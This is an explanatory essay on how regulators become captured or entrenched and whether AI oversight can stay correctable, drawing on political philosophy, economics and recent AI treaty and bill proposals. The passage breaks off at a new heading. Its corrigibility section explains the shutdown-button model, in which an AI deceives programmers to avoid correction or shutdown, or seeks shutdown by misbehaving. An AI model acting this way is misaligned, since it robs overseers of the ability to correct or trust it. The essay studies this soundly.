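# How oversight authorities become captured or entrenched, and whether AI oversight can stay correctable

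## What oversight authorities are for, and how they can go wrong

An oversight body is an organisation, public or private, whose job is to check what others do. If it also has legal power to make or enforce rules, it is a regulator. Societies set up regulators for food, aircraft, banks and medicines because individuals cannot inspect these things themselves, and because they want somebody with the power to act on the results. People now make the same case for artificial intelligence, which raises the old worry that a body created to protect people's ability to decide for themselves can end up serving an industry, a ruler, its own survival or its own procedures.

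Suppose a legislature creates a regulator that examines each new model from a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable AI models) and can block its release if it finds the model too dangerous. Current AI bills contain similar powers. Citizens elect the legislature, the legislature appoints and funds the regulator, and the regulator checks the developer. Under this arrangement, the developer's managers can no longer decide alone what to sell, nor can citizens decide alone what to use, since a blocked model never reaches them. Both have given up some of their agency, the capacity of people to choose and act for themselves. They hope to get agency back in return if the regulator prevents harms such as fraud and attacks, which also take agency from their victims.

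The regulator has authority in the sense that its order is supposed to give the developer's managers a reason to comply because the regulator issued it, whatever they think of the order. A doctor's authority is different, since a diagnosis gives a patient a reason to believe something.

### Why anyone should obey

The philosopher Robert Paul Wolff argued in 1970 that nobody should obey in that sense. In his view, a rational person has a duty always to act on their own judgement of right and wrong, and breaks that duty by doing something simply because an authority commanded it. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave an influential reply, known as the service conception of authority. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) quotes Raz's own wording of its parts.

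Under the normal justification thesis, the core of Raz's account, A normally has authority over B if B is likely to act better on the reasons B already has by treating A's directives as binding than by trying to follow those reasons unaided. The directives should themselves rest on those reasons. In the example, the developer's managers already have reason not to release a model that would help somebody build a weapon, but they also face pressure from investors, rivals and a launch date. If the regulator judges the danger better than they would under that pressure, they act better on their own reasons by complying. Raz thought that the ability to secure coordination was a major source of legitimate political authority, perhaps the main one. This applies here too, because several developers might each be willing to wait for more testing if the others also wait, and a common rule assures them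 that the others will.

Raz added the pre-emption thesis, which holds that a legitimate directive replaces the considerations it covers rather than being weighed alongside them. If the managers treated a refusal as just another consideration, they would be relying on their own judgement again and would lose any benefit from the regulator's better judgement. Owens's *What Is the Problem with Authority?* quotes Raz's phrase that authority "removes the decision from one person to another".

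Raz limited this justification in two ways. It covers only the people and subjects for which following the directive works better, so Raz doubted that any state has all the authority it claims. Under the independence condition, it also does not apply where deciding for oneself matters more than deciding well. Government psychologists might be able to choose better friends for a man than he would, but it would still be better for him to choose them himself.

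Even a good regulator helps people by making decisions for them, so it works by displacing their agency, and better staff would not change that. Whether it still passes Raz's test depends on the underlying dangers, and people who have stopped weighing those dangers get worse at judging whether it does. Raz requires that people be able to form reliable beliefs about whether an authority is legitimate, but Placani, in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, doubts that they can. Other critics have said that it is irrational to ignore the facts of a particular case because of a rule. Raz answered that people should watch for clear cases in which to override the rule and follow it in the rest. That would work if the regulator approved a plainly lethal model, but it works less well against slow drift, in which no single decision is a clear case.

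An oversight authority may also be good at deciding questions that it shouldn't decide. Specialists are probably better than most people at finding out whether a model would help a novice make a pathogen. But people may have good reason to decide for themselves how much risk their society should run for the sake of cheaper medicine, or whether children should learn from AI tutors, even if they decide worse than specialists would. A regulator that starts by testing models for pathogen risk could end up settling how children learn, through a series of small steps that it takes competently. The political philosopher Anna Stilz describes where this could lead: when institutions no longer reflect people's judgements and priorities, "it can become difficult to maintain any sense of oneself as an agent".

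Several philosophers think that good results are not enough to give someone authority. Stephen Darwall gives the example of a financial adviser whose clients would grow richer by doing as they were told, but who has no standing to demand that they do it. In Thomas Christiano's example, George, an opponent of the Nazis, agrees to run a chemical weapons factory for them because he will run it worse than anyone else they could find. He serves his own reasons better by following their orders than by refusing the post, so their orders pass Raz's test, yet it seems perverse to say that the Nazis have authority over him. Raz had replies (for instance, that an adviser may only be offering conditional recommendations), but one part of the objection still stands and matters for regulators. Scott Hershovitz argues in *Legitimacy Democracy and Razian Authority* that the normal justification thesis does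 not capture the conditions under which a democratic authority is legitimate. If he is right, the regulator needs good judgement about models, but it also has to answer to the people it binds, and somebody has to make it do so.

### Who guards the guardians

The Roman satirist Juvenal, joking about husbands who set guards over their wives, asked who would guard the guards. Plato had been more trusting, and in the *Republic* Glaucon thinks it absurd that a guardian should need a guard. If Juvenal was right that guards need guarding, a second guard must watch the first, a third must watch the second, and so on without end. This is the regress of guardians. In the example, the legislature watches the regulator, but legislators take campaign money and have careers to think of, so someone must watch them too.

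The economist Leonid Hurwicz's Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (2007), treated guards, like everyone else, as players in a game who can make illegal moves as well as legal ones. Enforcement succeeds when illegal moves leave players worse off than legal ones. There need not be a final guardian, because guards can watch each other in a circle. Hurwicz imagined a treasure with three guards, whom we can call Ann, Ben and Cal. Ann guards the treasure, Ben checks on Ann, Cal checks on Ben, and Ann also checks on Cal. Elections can complete a similar circle. The regulator watches the developer, legislators watch the regulator, and voters can remove the legislators, while the voters live under the rules that the regulator enforces.

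Hurwicz also allowed for honest "intervenors", judges or officials whose own standards rule out corruption and who have enough power or respect to restrain others. But the argument does not depend on them. In one of Hurwicz's examples, officials took bribes and passed a percentage to their supervisors, who passed a percentage to theirs. Unelected higher judicial officials then ran a sting operation and had the culprits arrested. Hurwicz thought it reasonable to attribute the sting to self-interest, since it advanced the careers of those who ran it and protected them from blame.

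Every official in the bribery story had a supervisor, but supervision failed because the supervisors shared the bribes. Hurwicz said the circle works if watching produces truthful behaviour. He also granted that self-interest will not always produce honest conduct, and gave Prohibition as an example of a law that nobody managed to enforce. The regress therefore doesn't need to end in a perfect guardian, but the watchers have to see what is going on, have the power to act on it, and gain more by acting than by joining in.

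Voters may not know enough to judge an oversight authority. In *Fighting Power with Power* (2021), the political theorist Samuel Bagg doubts that elections let the people control the state, because most people know very little about politics and the better informed tend to decide in ways that affirm their group identities. Bagg still values elections because incumbents have strong incentives not to abuse power brazenly when no faction has a secure grip on it. Voters are even worse placed to judge a regulator of AI models, since they have never seen the models it blocked. *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* sets out three requirements for effective public challenge that go beyond the vote: the capability to organise, a separation of powers, and access to independent information.

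### Two ways for correction to fail

Those who watch a regulator may notice that something has gone wrong and still be unable to fix it. The statute may protect the regulator's members for long terms, fees from developers may free it from dependence on the legislature's budget, and a treaty may bar any one country from altering its powers. Lawyers and political scientists call a rule or body entrenched when it is harder to change than an ordinary decision, whether by design or because interests have come to depend on it. In the worst case, nobody can change the body at all, even if most people would now choose otherwise.

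The opposite failure is that an oversight body changes too easily under pressure from people who have no right to change it. A minister might phone the regulator's head to get a friend's model approved, or a developer might get a testing standard weakened by threatening to move abroad. Bagg calls the result "state capture", a broad term for any case in which public power serves a faction or a private interest at the public's expense, from petty corruption to tyranny and apartheid. The economic theory of regulatory capture concerns the narrower case of a regulator that comes to serve the interests of those it regulates. Bagg argues that critics of bureaucracy see the danger of giving a central state too much power but miss the danger of giving it too little, which leaves private groups free to grow strong enough to take it over.

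The obvious remedies for capture and entrenchment can work against each other. Long fixed terms protect a regulator's head from pressure by ministers, but they also make a bad head harder for voters to remove. A sunset clause, which ends a body on a set date unless legislators renew it, gives the public a regular chance to get rid of a failed regulator, but developers can use the same chance to get rid of a successful one. A regulator can also be both captured and entrenched, doing what a large developer asks while remaining out of the public's reach. Describing an institution as "easy" or "hard" to change is therefore of little use without knowing who is trying to change it.

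### What "corrigible" means

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls an AI system corrigible if it tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. The system must also not manipulate or deceive them. It should tend to repair broken safety measures, or at least report the breakage. And it must preserve the programmers' ability to correct it, which includes making sure that any new systems it builds are also corrigible.

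They thought most advanced systems would lack these traits by default, without any malice. Suppose a system picks whatever action has the highest expected score on a utility function *U*, which assigns a number to each outcome. Its programmers then discover that they meant a different function and try to install it. A future in which the system stops pursuing *U* nearly always scores badly on *U*, so the system has an incentive to stop the change or hide the need for it.

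The paper studies a simple version of this problem with a shutdown button. The system acts, the programmers press the button or leave it alone, and the system acts again. It receives a reward *c* for shutting down after a press, and otherwise scores by its ordinary goals. Suppose that it can deceive the programmers, but that doing so lowers its score for running on by *k*. Let *q* be the chance of no press if it behaves honestly, *d* the amount by which deception raises that chance, and *v* its score for running on after deceiving them. The system then gains by deceiving whenever *d*(*v* − *c*) is greater than *qk*. As an invented example, suppose that running on honestly is worth 100, and that deception lowers this by 5 and cuts the chance of a press from 50 to 20 per cent. The system gains by deceiving if the reward for shutting down is below about 87. Too high a reward gives it a reason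 to seek shutdown. If it can raise the chance of a press to 80 per cent for the same loss of 5, it gains by doing so once the reward passes about 103, and it might misbehave on purpose to get its button pressed.

In this simple model, a reward equal to the most the system could earn by continuing to run removes both incentives. For the general problem, Soares and colleagues had no proposal that they could show met all their requirements. They doubted that adding penalties for deception would work, since a system that still gains from misleading people will search for ways to do so that the definition of "deception" misses. They thought it better to remove the incentive to deceive than to add a penalty that competes with it. The problem is still open, and GreaterWrong's *Corrigibility*, a reference page for a forum on AI safety, lists a fund for research on it that opened in July 2026.

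Some of this applies fairly well to institutions. Officials who would lose their careers if the model regulator closed have a reason to exaggerate the dangers it guards against, while those with better-paid jobs waiting at a developer may not mind if it closes and might even help close it. The demand about new systems also applies, since a regulator can hand its work to contractors or successor bodies that the legislature cannot reach.

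But an institution consists of people, who have agency of their own. Legislators cannot write these people's utility functions. They can only adjust pay, tenure, budgets and penalties, without knowing whether this will work. More importantly, Soares and colleagues assumed that the programmers were entitled to correct the system, whereas voters, ministers, courts and regulated companies often dispute who is entitled to correct a regulator. Corrigibility does not mean obeying whoever gives the order, so an official who refuses a minister's unlawful instruction to approve a model is not resisting correction in the relevant sense. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, describe corrigibility as following a human overseer's instructions without inappropriately influencing the overseer. The word "inappropriately" is important for institutions because a regulator has to tell the legislature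 about dangers it has found, even though alarming news may also help its budget. A corrigible institution, then, is one that those entitled to correct it can change, overrule or end without obstruction from its officials.

People who worry about these failures disagree about which to fear most. Some think powerful AI calls for a strong authority that is hard to undo. Others think regulators come to serve the industry they regulate. A third group expects rules and procedures to displace the purpose behind them, a fourth fears that an AI authority could end up ruling permanently, and a fifth thinks authorities should stay easy to correct.

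## The case for a strong authority that is hard to undo

Most regulation works by trial and error. A regulator approves a drug, doctors report injuries, and the regulator withdraws the drug and tests the next one more carefully. People who want an AI authority that is hard to undo think this method fails when one actor's mistake can be permanent for everyone. If a developer loses control of a system powerful enough to disempower humanity, nobody will be able to apply the lesson, and billions of people who had no part in the decision will have lost their agency for good. Blocking nine such systems only delays this outcome if the regulator gives way on the tenth.

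The regulator would also face the most pressure to give way over the most dangerous models. A model that could design weapons could probably also design medicines, earn its developer a fortune and keep its country ahead of rivals, so investors, ministers and voters would all have reasons to want it released. If any of them can overrule the regulator, it will tend to give way on the models that legislators created it to stop. On this view, before the pressure begins, legislators should make sure that none of these groups can overrule the regulator.

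### Tying one's own hands

The political theorist Jon Elster's *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979) made a story from Homer the standard illustration of precommitment, which means binding oneself now so that one cannot give in to a foreseen temptation later. Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens, whose song lured sailors to their deaths. He told his crew to plug their ears with wax, tie him to the mast, and tighten the ropes if he begged them to let him go. The ropes took away some of his freedom for a while, but they let him hear the song and survive.

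A government can have reason to abandon its own plan even if, unlike Ulysses, it never loses its mind. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), by the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott, showed that the best plan to announce may no longer be the best one to carry out once people have acted on the announcement. Economists call this time inconsistency. In one of the paper's examples, a government wants nobody to build houses on a flood plain, so it says that it will never pay for dams there. But once the houses are standing, they are worth protecting, and people build because they expect the government to protect them.

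A rule about releasing AI models could fail in the same way. Suppose a government announces that it will allow no model on the market without certain safeguards, which the developer has to build in from the start at a cost of $10 billion. The model is worth $50 billion to the country, but without safeguards it also carries an expected harm (the size of the possible damage multiplied by its probability) of $30 billion. If the developer finishes a model without them, the government gains nothing by refusing it and 50 − 30 = $20 billion by waiving the rule, so it waives the rule. The developer expects this and never builds the safeguards. If the government could not waive the rule, the developer would build them rather than lose the product, and the country would gain 50 − 10 = $40 billion. The power to make exceptions therefore leaves the country $20 billion worse off, even though waiving the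 rule is the better choice once the model is finished.

The example assumes that a country can weigh harm against profits. If the harm is irreversible, the risk also accumulates with each waiver. If each waiver carries a 2 per cent chance of an unrecoverable catastrophe, a government that grants 35 of them faces a slightly more than even chance of catastrophe, even if it had a respectable argument for each one.

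Companies face the same temptation with their own promises. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), pointed out that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had each promised to stop or pause development if their models outpaced their safeguards, and complained that none had taken meaningful steps to back up that promise. The complaint comes from politicians promoting a bill, but a company that is free to judge whether its own condition for stopping has been met will have to do so when it has the most to lose by stopping.

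Kydland and Prescott suggested making policy rules slow and difficult, rather than impossible, to change except in emergencies, for instance by having new rules take effect only after two years. In the example, such a delay would remove most of the temptation to grant a waiver, since a developer with a finished model could not wait two years for one. Legislators could still correct a bad rule, which matters because the arithmetic above depends on the safeguards being worth having. If the rule requires a useless test, every refusal to grant a waiver loses 50. The emergency exception is awkward for AI, because a government that wants to waive the rule can call a rival's progress an emergency.

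Elster came to doubt that the story of Ulysses fits politics very well. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) he stressed that people who write constitutions are often binding others, and quoted the historian Jens Arup Seip's remark that in politics nobody tries to bind himself. A legislature that sets up an AI authority to last fifty years is binding voters who are now children. It may also call its opponents' policies temptations because it expects to lose the next election. Supporters of a strong authority can answer that if people lose control of AI, those children won't be free to decide anything. That is a good answer for a small class of disasters, but it gives no reason to bind future voters on matters they could put right themselves, such as whether children should learn from AI tutors.

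### Bostrom's vulnerable world

A government's limits on itself do not bind anyone else. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, makes the best-known argument that a worldwide authority might be needed. It compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck, and an invention cannot be undone.

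To show what a black ball might be like, Bostrom imagines that physicists in the 1930s found a way to make a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. The physicist Leo Szilard, who makes the discovery, cannot persuade colleagues to keep quiet without telling them why, and telling them spreads the secret. If the US government closes every physics department, some of the dismissed students work out what the danger was. Scientists abroad also make the discovery. After a few cities have been destroyed, governments confiscate glass and batteries, pay informers and execute people for possession. Bostrom calls this the optimistic version, and in the other one order collapses.

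Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines devastation as the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in global output that lasts over a decade. The default condition is roughly the world as it is, with three features. States cannot reliably detect and stop small groups planning illegal acts. No mechanism reliably solves coordination problems between states when their vital security is at stake. People's motives also vary widely. Many actors pursue money, power or convenience, while a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at a high cost to themselves.

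Bostrom distinguishes four ways in which this condition could turn out to be fatal:

- Type-1, "easy nukes": a weapon becomes so destructive and so easy to make that somebody in the apocalyptic residual uses it.
- Type-2a, "safe first strike": a few powerful actors, such as states, can cause devastation and have incentives to do so, perhaps because whoever attacks first wins.
- Type-2b, "worse global warming": a great many actors each have a reason to do something slightly harmful, and the sum of what they do is devastating.
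- Type-0, "surprising strangelets": a technology has a hidden danger, and its inventors set off the disaster by accident. (Strangelets are a hypothetical form of matter that some people feared a particle accelerator might create.)

Bostrom then considers how the world could protect itself. Governments could restrict technology, but a general halt looks unattainable, and a selective ban has to hold in every country that might make the discovery. They could try to change people's motives, but if a weapon as destructive as a nuclear bomb were easy to make, they would have to reform almost everybody, since a few exceptions would be enough to cause a catastrophe. Preventive policing good enough to catch nearly everyone would deal with such easily made weapons. Global governance strong enough to make states keep their agreements would deal with conflicts between great powers, and some problems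 would need both. Bostrom pictures the extreme case as a "high-tech panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones and officers step in when software flags something suspicious.

Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He grants that a despot could use surveillance on this scale, and that a world authority might be captured or become a tyranny, which could be permanent because no outside rival would exist to bring it down. He also grants that a state takes a risk by building the machinery for "turnkey totalitarianism", even if nobody intends to use it that way. He claims that the hypothesis, if true, gives a reason for such powers, though other reasons might outweigh it.

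Bostrom says that in some scenarios the protective system would have to exist before the dangerous invention, which supports entrenchment more strongly than the panopticon does. The authority would then have to survive years in which nothing happens. Voters would see its burdens but never the disaster it was guarding against, and a quiet decade would look the same whether the authority had prevented a catastrophe or there had been none to prevent. A legislature could easily abolish it shortly before it was needed. This supports protecting an authority from impatience, but not making it impossible to abolish. Bostrom's argument requires an authority that can act in time, and such an authority could still answer to people who can replace its leaders.

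The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in California, thinks artificial superintelligence is a black ball. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by its governance researchers (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), defines superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks and argues that nobody knows how to make it safe. The danger combines several of Bostrom's types, since developers might cause the disaster by accident while competition gave each of them a reason to continue. Scher and colleagues think even a 10 per cent chance of extinction would justify a halt. Someone who thinks the chance is tiny, or expects an AI disaster to come in stages that people can recover from, can accept all of Bostrom's reasoning and still see no need for the authority.

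### Who decides, who can veto, and who can leave

The first serious attempt to create an authority of this kind was for atomic energy. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the US delegate to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an International Atomic Development Authority. It would own or manage all atomic work dangerous to world security, starting with the uranium mines, and would license and inspect the rest. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working.

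Recent proposals for AI would place less under international control. *A Narrow Path* (2024), by the campaigner Andrea Miotti and colleagues, proposes an international commission that limits the computing power used to train AI, with a tribunal for disputes. Scher and colleagues would give control to an Executive Council whose first members are the United States and China. Training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations would be illegal, and runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. Training some of the models that existed in 2025 had taken four or five times the upper limit. Nobody could keep more than 16 top-end AI chips, which together cost about half a million dollars in 2025, outside a monitored facility.

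Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), the bill would create a cabinet-level US Department of Artificial Intelligence, and developers would have to submit their plans to the department before starting work and get its final approval before releasing anything to the public. The sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, lists penalties of up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies.

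Baruch thought the authority would be worthless if a great power could veto its own punishment, so he insisted that the UN Security Council veto not protect violators. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, refused to give up the veto and wanted states to ban and destroy atomic weapons first. In December the commission endorsed the main American proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But it reported to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union still had its veto, and the plan came to nothing. Baruch needed Soviet consent for an authority that no great power could block, and the Soviet Union expected that authority to be used against it.

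Scher and colleagues draw the opposite lesson. They say that decision-making power should reflect geopolitical realities, and they want any change to need the consent of only a few parties so that the agreement stays flexible. On a council of two, each member in effect has a veto because neither can outvote the other. The United States and China could therefore change the arrangement together fairly easily, but most of the world would find it very hard to undo. Other powerful states might join the council later, but a country outside it would be bound by limits it had no vote on.

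A member would also gain little by leaving. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that a pause by both countries without worldwide enforcement might last a couple of years before someone else caught up. So they want the halt to cover every country, with sanctions and visa bans for those that stay out and action to disrupt their projects if needed. A country that left could expect the same treatment. Baruch's proposal had no procedure for leaving either, but the advisers whose report he drew on had considered that a government might seize the atomic plants on its soil. They wanted the plants spread among countries so that a seizure would clearly warn everyone else without giving the country responsible a decisive lead.

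The proposals also differ in how long they would last. Baruch named no end date. Miotti and colleagues want measures strong enough to prevent superintelligence for 20 years, and Scher and colleagues want a halt until the technology is safe, which they think could take decades. (The Non-Proliferation Treaty on nuclear weapons began with a 25-year term, which its members later made indefinite.) The Act would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI until the new department is fully staffed and has set clear rules, according to Stan (2026) in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. Advanced AI here means systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, ten times the upper limit in the MIRI draft.

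The Act is the harshest of these proposals as written, but it would be the easiest to undo. A later Congress could repeal the "permanent" ban like any other statute. A president can dismiss a cabinet secretary, and could shorten the pause by rushing out minimal rules or prolong it by leaving posts empty. The current president, Donald Trump, told the UN in September 2026 that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI. The department would have great power over developers but very little protection from politicians, which is nearly the opposite of the design that the precommitment argument supports.

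The bill's breadth would add to the pressure. It forbids anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any of six "precursor" characteristics, the first of which is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) notes that the sponsors' press release describes current models as able to automate research, so the bill would outlaw systems that frontier developers already have. Supporters may intend that, but a government that had to prosecute some of the country's most valuable companies would immediately face Kydland and Prescott's problem, and would probably look for exceptions. This may never happen, because the bill faces long odds in Congress, according to Cappelletti's *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

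Some people who want strong regulation still object to a permanent ban. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, supports a dedicated AI regulator and could accept a pause of several years until people understand alignment and regulation better, but opposes a permanent ban by one country alone. Scher and colleagues, who want a longer and wider halt than Marcus does, admit that their agreement would forgo useful AI, give up the American lead, risk leaks of secrets through inspection and open some paths to authoritarian rule. They think the race to superintelligence is more likely to lead to authoritarian rule than their agreement is. Much of their case relies on this comparison, which depends on how the council's two members would behave once they had the power.

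### Why anyone would keep the promise

All of this assumes that governments can bind themselves. Thomas Hobbes thought that a sovereign could not, because whoever can make laws can repeal the ones that trouble him: "he that is bound to himselfe onely, is not bound." Ulysses relied on ropes and a crew who couldn't hear him to keep him at the mast, but a state that signs an AI treaty has an army and no authority above it to enforce the treaty.

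In *Parchment and Politics* (2011), the legal scholar Daryl Levinson asks why a popular president would obey a constitution that forbids what the president and most of the country think necessary to win a war. Courts have no troops, so the usual answer, that they would step in, only raises the question of why presidents obey judges. James Madison, the main designer of the US Constitution, also doubted written limits on government, which he called "parchment barriers." He predicted that if a rebellion alarmed the people as well as the government, no written prohibition would stop them from suspending the right to challenge imprisonment in court.

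Yet presidents and majorities have broken constitutional rules far less often than would have suited them. Levinson's explanation starts from Madison's strategy of giving power to people whose interests would lead them to defend the constitution's values, instead of just writing the values down. This works only if those people's incentives stay in line with the rules and the arrangement that gives them power is itself stable. Madison never explained what would make the arrangement stable, and Levinson thinks modern social scientists haven't done much better. He argues that institutions become entrenched as citizens and officials plan around them, invest in them and use them to coordinate, so that even those who lose a particular decision may lose more by abolishing the institution. He suggests that this protects the structures and procedures for making decisions better than it protects particular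 policies. A party that loses one Senate vote still has reason to keep the Senate, where it can expect to win others, but it has no such reason to keep a tax it dislikes.

In an AI treaty, a bare promise never to train a model above a certain size would be a parchment barrier. It would hold only while the governments able to break it preferred a mutual halt to a race, so the treaty's drafters would have to give those governments lasting reasons to prefer the halt. Independent inspection by both the United States and China helps, because each wants to catch the other cheating and can trust its own inspectors. This arrangement works like Hurwicz's circle of guards and would fail in the same way if both governments decided that they would gain more by building superintelligence together, or by each ignoring what the other was doing.

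Levinson's distinction also applies to what a treaty should make hard to change. The limit of 10²⁴ operations is a policy, and it would work poorly as a permanent rule because better algorithms let developers get more capable models from the same amount of computing. Scher and colleagues expect such improvements and would let the limits change. It would make more sense to entrench the inspections, the council and the procedure for revising the limits, and to let people who follow the science set the limits themselves.

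The closest equivalent to Ulysses's ropes in these proposals is keeping most of the world's AI chips in monitored buildings. A government that renounced the treaty could not start a large training run the next day without throwing out the inspectors, and other governments would notice. A treaty can't stop a government from leaving, but it can make leaving slow and visible, as Baruch's advisers hoped to do with their scattered atomic plants. How long this would work depends on the technology. Scher and colleagues thought in 2025 that their proposal would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it at once, but warned that new methods of developing AI could weaken it. Every advance that lets developers do more with fewer chips makes it easier to leave without anyone noticing.

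## The case that regulators come to serve the industry they regulate

A regulator that can block one company's AI model can also shield another company from competition, so every AI company has a reason to want influence over it. Railroad companies understood this early. In an 1892 letter, Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president to make use of the Interstate Commerce Commission, which supervised the railroads, instead of seeking to repeal the law behind it. Olney wrote that the commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision while supervising almost nothing, and that as it aged it would become more inclined to "take the business and railroad view of things". Scholars have cited the letter as evidence of capture ever since, according to *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014).

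The people most worried about capture expect an AI regulator to be captured too. They think making the regulator hard to undo only makes control of it more valuable and then protects whoever gains that control.

### Large gains for a few, small losses for everyone else

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that, as a rule, an industry acquires its own regulation and has it "designed and operated primarily for its benefit".

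An industry can win rules that harm the public because few people have much at stake. Suppose a rule raises prices so that five firms gain $200 million each, or $1 billion in total, while 300 million people lose $4 each, or $1.2 billion in total, leaving the country $200 million worse off. Any one of the firms would profit even after paying for the whole lobbying campaign, as long as the campaign cost less than $200 million. A voter who spent an evening reading about the rule would give up more than $4 worth of time, with almost no chance of changing the outcome, so it is reasonable that most voters never hear of it.

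Legislators need what Stigler called "votes and resources", and firms can supply campaign money, party workers and business for a legislator's law practice. A legislator who refuses these firms gains little. Stigler remarked that nobody can win office on the combined support of everyone who opposes oil import quotas, farm subsidies and unnecessary navy shipyards. Each of these policies costs most people too little to decide their vote.

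Stigler thought an industry would usually prefer barriers against new competitors to a cash subsidy. US quotas on imported oil cost consumers at least $5 billion a year, although the industry would have found $2.5 billion in cash just as attractive. Stigler's explanation was that existing refiners would have had to share a cash subsidy with anyone who opened a new refinery. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated US airlines, had not let any new airline onto the main routes since its creation in 1938. *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026), in The Alpena News, cites the same board as a warning about AI.

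Industries also want help against substitutes for their products. When trucks began to take freight from the railroads, Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railroad station, but only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Wear on the roads can't explain that difference. Stigler compared the states and found that they allowed heavier trucks where railroads mostly carried freight over long distances, because trucks competed poorly on long hauls. But states also allowed heavier trucks where farmers owned many of them and where the roads were better, so the railroads were not the only influence on the limits.

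### Why an industry rarely gets everything

Sam Peltzman, a fellow economist, built that contest into the theory in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976). In his model, the regulator wants political support and can get it from both firms and consumers. Raising a price wins support from firms and loses it among consumers, so the regulator stops when a further rise would lose as much support as it gained. The resulting price is normally higher than competition would produce, which benefits the firms, but lower than a monopolist would choose.

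In the example of the five firms, people ignore a loss of $4, but they might well notice $40 and would certainly notice $400. An industry therefore gets its way most easily when the harm to each person is small or hard to see. This is a problem for AI regulation, because people can't easily see a slightly higher chance of a catastrophe.

Peltzman also told a story about how the balance can shift, which appears in *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (2022), a collection by Lancieri, Zingales and colleagues. In 1971 he served on a government committee that wanted more competition in freight. The truckers and their union lobbied hard against this, while the railroads and the businesses that shipped goods, which stood to gain, did very little. The committee gave up after the Republican leader in the House of Representatives summoned it and told it to drop the idea, because most House members had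 truckers and a branch of their union in their districts.

That Republican leader was Gerald Ford. As president a few years later, Ford told his economic advisers to make the same reform their highest priority, and within five years Congress had enacted everything on the committee's list. Peltzman attributes the change to inflation, which had made falling prices politically valuable, and to the billions Congress was spending on a bankrupt railroad. The truckers' lobby had looked unbeatable in 1971, but it could block reform only while politicians had little to lose by keeping the existing system.

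### The price of an official's silence

Stigler and Peltzman said little about what happens inside a regulator. Jean Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986) modelled an organisation in which a supervisor can learn something about a worker that the owner cannot see, and the worker can pay the supervisor to keep quiet. Jean-Jacques Laffont and Tirole applied the idea to Congress, a regulator and a firm in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1991). The firm knows whether its costs are high or low, but Congress doesn't. The regulator sometimes finds proof that they are low. It cannot forge proof, but it can report that it found none. Congress then has to allow for high costs, and the firm keeps the difference between that allowance and its actual costs as profit.

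The same reasoning works for a safety test. Suppose a developer gains $100 million if an official hides a bad result. Handing over cash is risky, so the developer offers favours instead, such as a well-paid job later. If each dollar spent on favours is worth 50 cents to the official, the developer can offer favours worth at most $50 million to the official. To keep the official honest, the public has to make reporting the result worth at least that much. More generally, if *G* is the developer's gain from hiding the result and *k* is the value to the official of each dollar spent on favours, the reward for honesty must be at least *k* × *G*.

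Governments do not pay inspectors $50 million for a test report, so they have to reduce *k* or *G*. A ban on taking jobs in the industry reduces *k*. If it cuts the value of a dollar of favours to 5 cents, a reward of $5 million is enough. Laffont and Tirole concentrated on *G*, and concluded that the way to deal with possible capture is to reduce interest groups' stake in regulation. In their model, Congress does this by paying the firm something closer to its actual costs instead of a fixed price. A low-cost firm then gains little by passing for a high-cost one, but it also has less reason to keep its costs down.

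This is an argument for giving officials less discretion. If an official can decide, based on a test, which developers must install expensive safeguards, hiding the result is worth a great deal to a developer. If the law requires the same safeguards in every model above a certain size, hiding the result might be worth only $20 million, and a $10 million reward would be enough to get the official to report it. But developers of harmless models would have to pay for safeguards they don't need. Laffont and Tirole were worried about officials who can be bribed to hide what they know, whereas Kydland and Prescott, who also preferred rules to discretion, were worried about governments that abandon their own plans.

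Some strict rules don't help. A law that automatically blocks any model with a bad test result stops the official from making exceptions, but hiding the result is still as profitable as before. Reducing the official's discretion prevents this kind of collusion only if the developer's treatment depends less on what the official reports. A rule based on the size of a model would need regular revision, like the computing limits in MIRI's draft treaty.

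### Capture without favours

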